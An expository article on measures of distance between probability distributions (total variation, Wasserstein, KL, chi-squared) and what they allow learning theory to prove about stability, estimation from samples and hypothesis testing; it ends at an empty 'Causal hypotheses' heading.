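# How the choice of distance between beliefs shapes what can be proved about learning systems

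## Ways of measuring the distance between two beliefs

In statistics, control theory and machine learning, a *belief* is a probability distribution over something a learner does not know, such as a robot's position, which of several hypotheses is true, or the reward an action will bring. For example, a navigation program's belief might assign probability 0.7 to "the robot is in the corridor" and 0.3 to "the robot is in the office". In work on controlling systems whose state is partly hidden, the word has a narrower meaning, the distribution of the current state given every observation so far and every past action (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025, *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*).

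Beliefs in practice are approximations. An engineer estimates them from a finite sample, rounds them to fit a grid, or starts from a convenient prior. Theorems about learning can justify these approximations by showing that a small change in a belief causes only a small change in the prediction, decision or expected reward computed from it. Whether this is true depends on how one measures the change in belief. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) compares ten ways of measuring it, and gives sequences of distributions that converge under one but stay at the maximum distance under another. Learning theory mostly uses total variation, the Wasserstein distance, the KL and chi-squared divergences, and weak convergence.

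### Convergence, continuity and stability

The distance between two numbers $x$ and $y$ is $\lvert x-y\rvert$. A sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots$ *converges* to $x$ if, for every positive tolerance, the distance from $x_n$ to $x$ eventually drops below the tolerance and stays there. A map $F$ is *continuous* if $F(x_n)$ converges to $F(x)$ whenever $x_n$ converges to $x$.

Continuity doesn't limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. A stronger property, being *Lipschitz*, does. $F$ is Lipschitz with constant $C$ if its output never changes by more than $C$ times the change in its input. The square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 but not Lipschitz there, since moving the input from 0 to 0.0001 moves the output by 0.01, a hundred times as far, and this factor grows without limit as the step from 0 shrinks.

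All of this carries over to beliefs once a distance between distributions replaces $\lvert x-y\rvert$. Practitioners want Lipschitz results because they give numerical bounds. In *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems*, Mémoli, Vose and Williamson (2024) call a quantity stable if it changes by at most a constant times how far the learning problem moved. They also explain why it helps if the distance obeys the triangle inequality (a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route). If each of $k$ successive changes moves the problem by at most $\varepsilon$, the total movement is at most $k\varepsilon$, so a theorist can bound the effects of noisy data, a substitute loss function and a small sample separately, then add the bounds.

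Sometimes we have only a rule for which sequences of distributions converge, without a numerical distance. For the purposes of learning theory, such a rule is a *topology*. One topology is *finer*, or stricter, than another if fewer sequences converge under it.

### Distances from test functions

Write $\mathbb{E}_P f$ for the average of a function $f$ when outcomes follow the distribution $P$. One way to compare $P$ with $Q$ is to choose a class $\mathcal{F}$ of *test functions* and look for the largest disagreement between their averages:

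$$d(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \lvert \mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f\rvert .$$

Here sup means the maximum, or the value that the disagreements approach if there is no maximum. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (Agrawal and Horel, 2020) studies distances of this form, which are called integral probability metrics. The choice of $\mathcal{F}$ determines the distance and its properties.

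**Total variation (TV)** comes from all functions with values between 0 and 1, with no requirement of smoothness. An event corresponds to the function that equals 1 where the event happens and 0 elsewhere, and it turns out that events alone already reach the maximum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{A}\ \lvert P(A)-Q(A)\rvert .$$

TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. (Some authors, including Agrawal and Horel, use twice this value.) Suppose a fair coin decides whether an outcome comes from $P$ or from $Q$, and an observer sees the outcome and guesses which. The best possible guesser is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. TV doesn't depend on how far apart outcomes are, and shuffling their labels leaves it unchanged.

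**The Wasserstein distance ($W_1$)** does depend on geometry. Its test functions are the Lipschitz functions with constant 1. An equivalent definition pictures each distribution as a heap of earth, and Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, describe the distance as the least effort that reshapes one heap into the other, where carrying mass $m$ over a distance $d$ costs $m\times d$. In symbols,

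$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf\ \mathbb{E}\,d(X,Y),$$

where the infimum (the counterpart of sup for minima) runs over all *couplings*, that is, all ways of drawing $X$ and $Y$ jointly so that $X$ alone follows $P$ and $Y$ alone follows $Q$. Any coupling one can think of therefore gives an upper bound at once. On the number line there is a third formula, the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which is usually the easiest to compute.

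$P_n$ **converges weakly** to $P$ if $\mathbb{E}_{P_n}f\to\mathbb{E}_P f$ for every bounded continuous function $f$. These expectations may converge at very different speeds for different functions, so the definition gives a topology but no numerical distance. The *bounded-Lipschitz* metric provides one by taking the largest difference in expectation over functions whose largest absolute value and Lipschitz constant add up to at most 1. Demirci and colleagues use this metric alongside TV and $W_1$.

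### Distances from ratios

The KL and chi-squared divergences start instead from the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. For distributions on a countable set,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},\qquad \chi^2(P\Vert Q)=\sum_x \frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)},$$

and integrals over densities replace the sums in the continuous case. KL is the average log ratio under $P$, and chi-squared is the variance of the ratio under $Q$, the reference distribution. If $P$ allows an outcome that $Q$ rules out, both are infinite.

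Neither is a distance in the strict sense, because order matters and the triangle inequality fails. Suppose three coins have probabilities of heads 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, KL is 0.144 from the first to the second and 0.092 from the second to the third. These add up to 0.236, but KL from the first directly to the third is 0.511. Mémoli and colleagues' method of adding up small changes therefore needs further argument before it can be used with KL.

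In return, divergences are sensitive to where the probabilities differ. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions on ten points with the uniform one. The first puts 0.6 on a single point and 0.1 on each of four others; the second puts 0.2 on each of five points. Both are at TV distance 0.5 from uniform, but the first has a KL divergence of 1.075 and a chi-squared divergence of 3, while the second has 0.693 and 1.

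The choice of distance can change how long a process seems to take to converge. Gibbs and Su give the example of a random walk on lists of $n$ entries, where each entry has $2^n$ possible values and each step replaces a randomly chosen entry with a uniformly random value. The walk gets close to uniform within $n\log n$ steps under TV, but it takes $2n\log n$ under KL, and under chi-squared the number of steps grows like $n^2$. An entry that has not yet been replaced leaves far too much probability on its starting value. The chi-squared divergence squares that excess and divides it by the value's tiny probability under the uniform distribution.

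### Three examples

In each of the following examples a sequence $P_n$ converges weakly to a limit $P$.

Let $P$ put all its mass at 0 and $P_n$ all its mass at $1/n$. The event "the outcome is 0" has probability 1 under $P$ and 0 under $P_n$, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 1 for every $n$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is $1/n$, because all the mass has to move a distance of $1/n$.

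A rare, distant outcome can keep $W_1$ from shrinking even as $\mathrm{TV}$ goes to 0. Let $P$ again put all its mass at 0, and let $P_n$ move a fraction $1/n$ of it to the point $n$. The largest difference between the probabilities they give any event is $1/n$, so $\mathrm{TV}=1/n$. But a mass of $1/n$ has moved a distance of $n$, so $W_1=(1/n)\times n=1$ for every $n$. $W_1$ can't be smaller than the difference between the means, and the mean is 0 under $P$ and 1 under every $P_n$.

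Let $P$ be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Let $P_n$ divide that interval into $2n$ equal stripes, with density 2 on the odd-numbered stripes and 0 on the others. The odd-numbered stripes together have probability 1 under $P_n$ and ½ under $P$, and no event has a larger difference in probability, so the total variation distance (TV) is ½ for every $n$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. The gap between them rises from 0 to $1/(2n)$ across each odd-numbered stripe and falls back to 0 across the next, which makes $n$ triangles of area $1/(4n^2)$ each, so $W_1=1/(4n)$. $P_n$ also converges weakly to $P$, because a continuous function hardly varies across two neighboring stripes once they are thin.

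| | TV | $W_1$ | $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\Vert P)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 1 | $1/n$ | infinite | infinite |
| Rare, distant outcome | $1/n$ | 1 | infinite | $\log\frac{n}{n-1}$ |
| Stripes | ½ | $1/(4n)$ | $\log 2$ | infinite |

The second row shows how much the order of the arguments matters for KL. It also shows that KL in one direction can shrink to zero while the average outcome stays wrong by one unit.

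### Which kind of closeness implies which

Some implications hold on any space. Gibbs and Su prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)\le\log\bigl(1+\chi^2(P\Vert Q)\bigr)\le\chi^2(P\Vert Q),$$

and *Pinsker's inequality* links KL to TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)} .$$

A small chi-squared divergence therefore implies a small KL divergence, which implies a small TV distance. Convergence in TV implies weak convergence, because bounded continuous functions are a subset of bounded functions. None of these implications reverses in general. The stripes converge weakly but not in TV, and the same is true of the binomial distribution, centered and rescaled. It converges weakly to the normal distribution by the central limit theorem, but its TV distance from the normal is always 1, because it puts all its probability on finitely many points, to which the normal gives probability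 0.

The place of $W_1$ in this order depends on the space. Suppose no two outcomes are farther apart than $D$, the *diameter*. Couple $X$ and $Y$ so that they differ as rarely as possible; that probability is exactly TV. When they differ, they differ by at most $D$, and so

$$W_1(P,Q)\le D\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the diameter is unbounded, the inequality no longer limits $W_1$ in terms of TV. Moving a shrinking amount of probability to an increasingly distant outcome can send TV to zero while $W_1$ stays away from zero. Shifting a point mass by a shrinking distance sends $W_1$ to zero while TV stays at its maximum. On the real line, therefore, convergence in either distance does not imply convergence in the other.

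Panaretos and Zemel note that convergence in $W_1$ is equivalent to weak convergence plus convergence of the average size of the outcome. On a compact space (in ordinary Euclidean space, a closed and bounded region), weak convergence implies the second condition, because the size of the outcome is a bounded continuous function. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, use the fact that on compact spaces a sequence of beliefs converges in $W_1$ exactly when it converges weakly.

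On a finite set most of these distinctions vanish. If $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between two different points, then

$$d_{\min}\cdot\mathrm{TV}\le W_1\le D\cdot\mathrm{TV},$$

and weak convergence just means that the probability of each point converges. TV, $W_1$ and weak convergence then agree about every limit. One might conclude that none of this matters on a computer, where every belief lives on a finite set. But the constants remain. On a grid from 0 to 1 with spacing 0.001, the two sides of the inequality differ by a factor of 1,000, and point masses on neighboring grid points still have TV 1 and $W_1$ 0.001.

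Even with only two possible outcomes, KL can be infinite when TV is small. A coin that lands heads with probability $1/n$ is at TV distance $1/n$ from a coin that never lands heads, but its KL divergence relative to that coin is infinite. This cannot happen if $Q$ gives every point at least probability $q > 0$, because then $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q) \le \chi^2(P\Vert Q) \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}^2/q$.

### Four bounds on a difference of averages

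A learner usually needs to know how much the average of some function $f$, such as reward or error, changes when belief $Q$ replaces belief $P$. Call this change $\Delta=\lvert\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f\rvert$. Each distance between $P$ and $Q$ bounds $\Delta$ for a different class of functions.

For a bounded function,

$$\Delta\le(\max f-\min f)\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If we rescale $f$ to run from 0 to 1, its average equals the probability that $f$ exceeds a threshold $t$, averaged over $t$ from 0 to 1. For each $t$, that probability differs between $P$ and $Q$ by at most their TV distance, so the average does too.

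For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$,

$$\Delta\le L\cdot W_1(P,Q),$$

because under any coupling $f(X)$ and $f(Y)$ differ by at most $L\,d(X,Y)$. The function need not be bounded.

For a function with finite variance under the reference distribution,

$$\Delta\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q(f)\cdot\chi^2(P\Vert Q)} .$$

*Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (2016) gives this as the Chapman–Robbins bound. The bound follows in one line from writing $\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f$ as the average under $Q$ of $(P/Q-1)(f-\mathbb{E}_Q f)$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

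The KL bound asks for more. A function is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma$ under $Q$ if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, or precisely, if $\log\mathbb{E}_Q e^{\lambda(f-\mathbb{E}_Q f)}\le\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every number $\lambda$. For such functions

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)} .$$

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states the inequality for variables that are sub-Gaussian under both distributions, but they only need to be sub-Gaussian under $Q$. The proof uses a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which Agrawal and Horel take as their starting point: $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_P g-\log\mathbb{E}_Q e^g$ for any suitable function $g$. Setting $g=\lambda(f-\mathbb{E}_Q f)$, where $\lambda$ has the same sign as $\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q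 f$, makes the right-hand side at least $\lvert\lambda\rvert\Delta-\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. This lower bound equals $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ when $\lvert\lambda\rvert=\Delta/\sigma^2$, and rearranging gives the inequality. A function with range $R$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=R/2$ (Hoeffding's lemma), so Pinsker's inequality is the special case $R=1$.

The striped example shows how much the match between function and distance matters. $P$ is now the striped distribution with $n=100$, which gives 200 stripes, and $Q$ is the uniform distribution. We compare two functions, the outcome itself, $f(x)=x$, and a function that equals 1 on the filled stripes and 0 elsewhere.

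| | $f(x)=x$ | Filled-stripe function |
|---|---|---|
| True difference of averages | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| Range × TV | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lipschitz constant × $W_1$ | 0.0025 | no bound |
| Variance and chi-squared | 0.289 | 0.5 |
| Sub-Gaussian ($\sigma=\tfrac12$) and KL | 0.589 | 0.589 |

Which distance is better depends on the function the learner is averaging. For the smooth function, the Wasserstein bound is exact, while the total variation (TV) bound is 200 times too large. The Wasserstein bound does not apply to the function with jumps, but the TV bound is exact.

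Unbounded functions raise a separate problem, as the example of the rare, distant outcome shows. Let $P$ be the point mass at 0, let $Q$ put mass $1/n$ at the point $n$ and the rest at 0, and let $f(x)=x$ on the whole line. The TV bound is useless because $f$ has no finite range. The chi-squared divergence is only $1/(n-1)$, but the variance of $f$ under $Q$ is $n-1$. Their product is 1, which is exactly the difference between the expectations of $f$ under $P$ and $Q$. So even when the divergence is tiny, the expectations can differ substantially if the function has a large variance under the reference distribution.

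### Adding noise turns Wasserstein closeness into total variation closeness

The small shift keeps TV at 1 because an observer with perfect vision can tell 0 from $1/n$. Blur the observer's vision and the distinction fades. Mariucci and Reiß (2017), in *Wasserstein and total variation distance between marginals of Lévy processes*, prove a precise version. Let $P$ and $Q$ be distributions on the number line, and let $P_\sigma$ and $Q_\sigma$ be the distributions that result from adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

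$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\sigma,Q_\sigma)\le\frac{W_1(P,Q)}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

Mariucci and Reiß prove this result for a broad class of noise densities. The Gaussian case needs only basic probability. Fix an event $A$, and let $h(t)$ be the probability that $t$ plus noise lands in $A$. The probability of $A$ under $P_\sigma$ is then the average of $h$ under $P$, and the same holds for $Q_\sigma$ and $Q$. So it suffices to find a Lipschitz constant for $h$ and apply the Wasserstein bound.

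If two starting points $s$ and $t$ are a distance $d$ apart, then $h(s)$ and $h(t)$ are the probabilities of the same event under two bell curves whose centers are $d$ apart, so they differ by at most the TV between those curves. The curves cross halfway between their centers, and the TV between them equals the area under a single bell curve within $d/2$ of its center. That region has width $d$ and the curve's peak height is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the area is at most $d/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. This gives the Lipschitz constant we need, $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. The bound does not depend on $A$, so it also holds for the largest gap over all events, which is TV.

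With $\sigma=0.1$ and $n=100$, the TV between the point masses at 0 and 0.01 falls from 1 to at most 0.0399, and the TV for the striped distribution falls from 0.5 to at most 0.01. The constant in the bound cannot be improved, because Mariucci and Reiß check that the bound is correct to first order for two point masses a small distance apart. Once $W_1$ exceeds about $2.5\sigma$, the bound is above 1, the largest possible TV, and gives no information. This is expected, since noise cannot mask a shift much larger than itself. Their theorem covers only the line, but the bell-curve argument also works in higher dimensions if the noise is equally strong in every direction.

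Sensor noise does this smoothing automatically. If two beliefs about a robot's position are close in $W_1$, the distributions of readings they predict are close in TV, even if the beliefs themselves don't overlap.

### The trade-off between continuity and attainability

A stricter distance makes more functions of beliefs continuous, but it also makes it harder for estimates to converge. A function is continuous if, whenever a sequence of beliefs converges, the function's values converge to its value at the limit. A stricter distance gives a finer topology, in which fewer sequences converge, so more functions meet this condition. Continuity is useful only for estimates that do converge, so the strictest distance is not always the best choice.

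Kara and Yüksel study a controller designed for a slightly wrong prior. Under mild conditions, the lowest achievable expected cost is continuous in the prior under total variation (TV), but in general not under weak convergence. An engineer who estimates the prior by tallying independent observations gets weak convergence to the true prior, but in general not convergence in TV, so the continuity result may not apply. Using KL divergence would make this problem worse because it is stricter than TV, by Pinsker's inequality. Kara and Yüksel call it very restrictive.

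The usual remedy is an extra assumption that allows a weaker distance to replace a stronger one. In a recent example, Demirci and colleagues replace a continuous state space with a finite grid. The grid model never approaches the true model in TV, so a guarantee stated in TV does not improve as the grid gets finer. They then assume that the distribution of observations, measured in TV, is Lipschitz in the true state, which holds for Gaussian sensor noise. Under that assumption, $W_1$ can replace TV for measuring errors in how the state moves, and the guarantee tightens as the grid gets finer.

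## What samples can teach, and in which distance

A learner who doesn't know a distribution $P$ usually begins by taking independent draws $X_1,\dots,X_n$ from it. The simplest estimate of $P$ is the *empirical distribution* $P_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each draw. Varadarajan proved in 1958 that in every separable metric space (one where some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to all the others), $P_n$ converges weakly to $P$ with probability 1, whatever $P$ is. In *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026) give an equivalent form of the theorem, in which the bounded-Lipschitz distance between $P_n$ and $P$ goes to zero with probability 1.

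The proof uses the strong law of large numbers, which guarantees that the sample average of any one bounded continuous function converges to its true average with probability 1. Weak convergence requires this for all such functions at once, and there are uncountably many. In a separable space, it is enough to check a well-chosen countable list. Convergence fails with probability 0 for each function on the list, and because the list is countable, convergence holds for all of them at once with probability 1.

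Wellner (1981) extended the result to independent draws from different distributions. The empirical distribution then approaches the average of those distributions, provided one compact set holds nearly all the probability of every average. Draws that depend on one another, such as successive readings from one sensor, need other arguments.

### Estimation in total variation

If $P$ is continuous, the TV distance between the empirical distribution $P_n$ and $P$ is 1 at every sample size, because $P$ gives the observed points probability 0. For the same reason, KL and chi-squared are infinite in both directions.

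Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, explain why a learner might still want closeness in TV. The natural way to decide which of two continuous distributions produced a new observation is to compare its likelihood under each, but an empirical distribution gives no useful likelihood at a point outside its sample. An estimate within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ in TV, however, gives the probability of every event to within $\varepsilon$.

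A histogram estimates $P$ by dividing space into cells and spreading each cell's share of the sample evenly over the cell. Abou-Jaoude showed in 1976 that if $P$ has a density, even one that isn't smooth, the histogram converges to $P$ in TV with probability 1, provided the cells shrink and the number of cells in any bounded region grows more slowly than the sample size $n$.

Without a density, no estimator has such a guarantee. Devroye and Györfi proved in 1990 that for every estimator there is a distribution $P$ on which its TV error is at least ¼ at every sample size, with probability 1. They encode an infinite string of bits $b(1),b(2),\dots$ in $P$. Each draw is a number written in base three, so that different strings of 0s and 1s give different numbers. Its $k$th digit is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 if $b(k)=1$, and always 0 if $b(k)=0$. Let $A_k$ be the event that the $k$th digit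 is 0. Its probability is 1 if $b(k)=0$ and ½ if $b(k)=1$.

Any estimate of $P$ yields a guess at each bit. The guess is 0 if the estimate gives $A_k$ a probability above ¾, and 1 otherwise. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least ¼ on $A_k$, so its TV error is at least ¼. It remains to show that, with probability 1, some guess is wrong. Suppose fair coin flips chose the string $b$. When $b(k)=1$, all $n$ draws have 0 as their $k$th digit with probability $2^{-n}$, and the sample then looks exactly as it would if $b(k)$ were 0. So even the best guesser gets each bit wrong with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. Because there are infinitely many bits, at least one guess is wrong with probability 1. Since this holds at every $n$ for a random string, at least one particular string has this property at every $n$.

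The $P$ in this proof has no point masses, yet it puts all its probability on a set of length zero. Data that satisfy an exact constraint, such as points on a curve in the plane, also have no density in the surrounding space. A learner who knows the curve can draw a histogram along it, so the difficulty comes from not knowing where the probability is concentrated.

On the positive integers, the empirical distribution does converge in TV for every $P$, but how fast depends on $P$. The expected error at the integer $i$ is at most $\sqrt{P(i)/n}$, and summing gives

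$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_n,P)\le\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}\sum_i\sqrt{P(i)} .$$

If $P$ has at most $k$ possible values, the sum is at most $\sqrt k$. With 100 values, 2,500 draws are therefore enough to make the expected error at most 0.1. With no limit on the number of values, no sample size is enough for all $P$. For example, a thousand draws from a uniform distribution on a million values miss at least 99.9% of them. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, handle this case by computing the bound from the sample, with $P_n$ in place of $P$ in the sum. The learner can't know in advance how many draws it will need, but can tell from the data how good the estimate is.

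Estimation is harder in KL. Györfi, Páli and van der Meulen showed in 1994 that every estimator on the positive integers has infinite KL error for some $P$, even among distributions with finite entropy. An estimator has to reserve some probability for the integers it hasn't seen, and however it does this, some $P$ has a heavy enough tail to make the average log ratio infinite.

### Sample sizes in $W_1$ and in total variation

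The Wasserstein distance has no trouble with curves or point masses, but it has trouble with dimension. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that in $d$ dimensions

$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P_n,P)\le C\cdot\begin{cases}n^{-1/2}& d=1\\ n^{-1/2}\log(1+n)& d=2\\ n^{-1/d}& d\ge 3,\end{cases}$$

as long as the tails of $P$ are light enough. Precisely, the average of $\lvert X\rvert^q$ must be finite for some $q>2$ when $d\le2$, and for some $q>d/(d-1)$ when $d\ge3$. The constant $C$ depends on $d$, $q$ and that average. Ignoring $C$, an error of 0.1 takes about 100 draws in one dimension, 1,000 in three and $10^{10}$ in ten. Halving the error then multiplies the sample by 4, 8 and 1,024.

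The exponent for $d\ge3$ cannot be improved. If we draw $n$ points from the uniform distribution on a cube and divide the cube into $n$ equal cells, each cell has a side proportional to $n^{-1/d}$ and is empty with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. Much of the mass in the empty cells has to travel a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$ to reach the nearest drawn point. The uniform distribution is very smooth, so assuming that $P$ is smooth doesn't improve the exponent for the empirical distribution.

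Heavy tails slow convergence in $W_1$ in any dimension. If the probability of an outcome beyond $r$ falls like $r^{-q}$, a sample of $n$ will often contain nothing beyond $n^{1/q}$, so it misses a mass of about $1/n$ at that distance. This alone adds about $n^{-(q-1)/q}$ to the $W_1$ error. With $q=1.5$ the error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so even on the line, an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 draws, compared with 100 when the tails are light.

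These numbers are discouraging only if the learner needs accurate averages for all Lipschitz functions at once. For one fixed function with values between 0 and 1, the sample average has a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$ in every dimension, so 25 draws are enough to bring it down to 0.1 or less. But the class of all Lipschitz functions is so rich in high dimension that, for any sample, some of the functions have sample averages far from their true means.

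Fournier and Guillin's 2013 theorem is still in use. *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) takes its $W_1$ rates from it, and Fournier (2022) made the constants explicit in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*.

A convergence rate in TV requires smoothness as well as a density. Suppose we group the stripes from the earlier example into neighboring pairs and flip a coin for each pair to decide which stripe gets all the density. If there are far more pairs than draws, most pairs contain no draws, and any estimator has an average TV error close to ½. A histogram would still converge eventually, because each of these distributions has a density, but with enough pairs it can need arbitrarily many draws to get close.

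Now suppose the density on the unit cube is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and use a histogram whose cells have side $h$. Averaging over a cell changes the density by at most $L\sqrt d\,h$. There are $h^{-d}$ cells, and the bound for discrete distributions applies to their shares of the sample. Together,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}\le\tfrac12\left(L\sqrt d\,h+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n h^d}}\right),$$

and $h=n^{-1/(d+2)}$ makes both terms shrink like $n^{-1/(d+2)}$.

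| Dimension | Draws for $W_1$ error 0.1, empirical distribution | Draws for TV error 0.1, histogram of a Lipschitz density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{12}$ |

All entries ignore constants. Smoother densities take fewer draws to estimate. If a density in $d$ dimensions has $s$ bounded derivatives, suitable kernel estimators (which replace each draw with a small bump) reach an error of order $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. With ten derivatives in ten dimensions, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 draws, though the constants can be large.

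Boeken and colleagues use the related fact that weak convergence and TV convergence are equivalent among distributions whose densities share an upper bound and a limit on how fast they vary. This lets us estimate a $P$ in this class by choosing the member closest to $P_n$ in the bounded-Lipschitz metric. By the triangle inequality, that member is at most twice as far from $P$ as $P_n$ is, so it converges to $P$ weakly, and therefore in TV.

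### Which hypotheses a sample can settle

Many questions about $P$, such as whether a coin is fair, have a yes-or-no answer. A hypothesis $H$ is then a subset of $W$, the set of distributions the learner considers possible. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, call $H$ *verifiable* if for every $\alpha>0$ there is a sequence of tests, one per sample size, such that each test declares $H$ with probability at most $\alpha$ when $H$ is false, and the probability of declaring $H$ goes to 1 as the sample grows when $H$ is true. $H$ is *refutable* if its negation is verifiable.

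Genin and Kelly prove that $H$ is verifiable exactly when it is *open* in the weak topology on $W$. This means that if a sequence in $W$ converges weakly to a member of $H$, all but finitely many of its terms are in $H$ too. The theorem has two conditions about boundaries, because no finite number of decimals can establish that a measurement lies exactly on one. First, the data must have probability 0 of falling on the boundary between a test's verdicts. Second, there must be a countable collection of open sets, each with a boundary of probability 0, whose unions give every open set of outcomes. The second condition holds if outcomes are discrete, or if every distribution in $W$ has a density on Euclidean space.

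"The coin is biased" is verifiable. A suitable test declares bias when the frequency of heads differs from ½ by more than

$$t_n=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2n^2}{3\alpha}} .$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, the margin is 0.095 after 1,000 flips and 0.012 after 100,000. It shrinks slowly enough that a fair coin has at most a 5% chance of *ever* being declared biased, but it does shrink toward zero, so any actual bias eventually exceeds it.

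"The coin is exactly fair" is refutable but not verifiable. For any fixed number of flips, the probability of each verdict changes continuously with the coin's bias, and the biases $\tfrac12+2^{-m}$ converge to ½ as $m$ grows. So a test that is likely to classify a fair coin as fair is almost as likely to classify a very slightly unfair coin as fair.

The same theorem limits what a sample can establish about TV itself. Let $W$ contain all distributions with a density on the interval from 0 to 1. The claim "$P$ is more than ¼ from uniform in TV" is verifiable. The claim "$P$ is less than ¼ from uniform in TV" is not, because the stripes converge weakly to the uniform distribution while staying at TV distance ½ from it. So a learner can find out that an estimate is bad in TV, but can't confirm that it is good without further assumptions.

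Dembo and Peres (1994), in *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing*, dropped the error bound and looked for tests of $H_0$ against $H_1$ that, with probability 1, make only finitely many mistakes. Such tests exist if $H_0$ and $H_1$ are disjoint and each is a countable union of closed sets in the weak topology on $W=H_0\cup H_1$. (A set is *closed* if it contains the limits of all its convergent sequences.) They proved the converse under the assumption that every distribution in $W$ has a density with a finite integral when raised to some power $p>1$. The converse fails without some condition. For example, if $P$ is a point mass at an unknown number, one exact observation shows whether the number is rational, although the set of point masses at irrational numbers is not a countable union of closed sets.

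Nobody measures a number exactly, and Boeken and colleagues build this into the definition. Their tests have open acceptance and rejection regions, so that enough decimals always confirm a verdict, and may also suspend judgment. For such tests the criterion is exact with no condition on the distributions. Coins with unknown probability $p$ of heads show the range of cases:

| $H_0$ | $H_1$ | Weak topology on $H_0\cup H_1$ | What a test can achieve |
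|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ rational | $p$ irrational | $H_1$ is not a countable union of closed sets | no test is eventually right for every $p$ |
| $p$ rational | $p$ is $\sqrt2$ plus a rational | both are countable unions of closed sets, neither is closed | eventually right, with no error bound valid for all $p$ |
| $p\le\tfrac12$ | $p>\tfrac12$ | $H_0$ is closed | also limits false rejections of $H_0$ |
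| $p<\tfrac12$ | $p>\tfrac12$ | both are open and closed | limits wrong verdicts both ways, but may suspend judgment for a long time |
| $p<\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ | $p>\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ | the hypotheses stay a fixed distance apart | one sample size works for all $p$ |

The second row is possible because both sets are countable, so we can list the members of each. After $n$ flips, we find the earliest entry on either list that lies within a small margin of the observed frequency, and answer with the list it came from. Only finitely many entries come before the true $p$, and as the margin shrinks, they all fall outside it.

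A more useful case is conditional independence, the property that $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated once $Z$ is known. Many methods for inferring causes from data test for it. TV limits preserve conditional independence, but weak limits don't. For each $n$, let $Z$ be normal with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, and let $X$ and $Y$ each equal $\tfrac{\sqrt n}{2}Z$ plus its own independent noise of variance ½. Then $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ for every $n$, and their correlation is always ½. As $n$ grows, $Z$ converges to 0, so in the limit $X$ and $Y$ are still dependent after conditioning on $Z$.

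Boeken and colleagues prove that if $Z$ can vary continuously and $W$ contains every distribution, no finite-precision test of conditional independence is eventually right for all of them. They approximate any distribution with finitely many point masses, then shift the masses slightly so that no two share a value of $Z$. Now $Z$ determines both $X$ and $Y$, which makes them conditionally independent. Every distribution is therefore a weak limit of conditionally independent ones. It is also a weak limit of conditionally dependent ones. Because the space of distributions is complete, the two hypotheses can't both be countable unions of closed sets, as such a test would require.

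Assuming smoothness again solves the problem, and the assumption is itself refutable. Suppose the distribution of $X$ given $Z=z$ changes with $z$ no faster than some fixed limit, measured in the bounded-Lipschitz metric, and $Z$ takes values in, for example, Euclidean space. Then conditional independence becomes closed, and a test with a bound on false rejections exists. The normal example violates any fixed limit once $n$ is large enough, because its dependence on $z$ has slope $\sqrt n/2$.

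### Causal hypotheses

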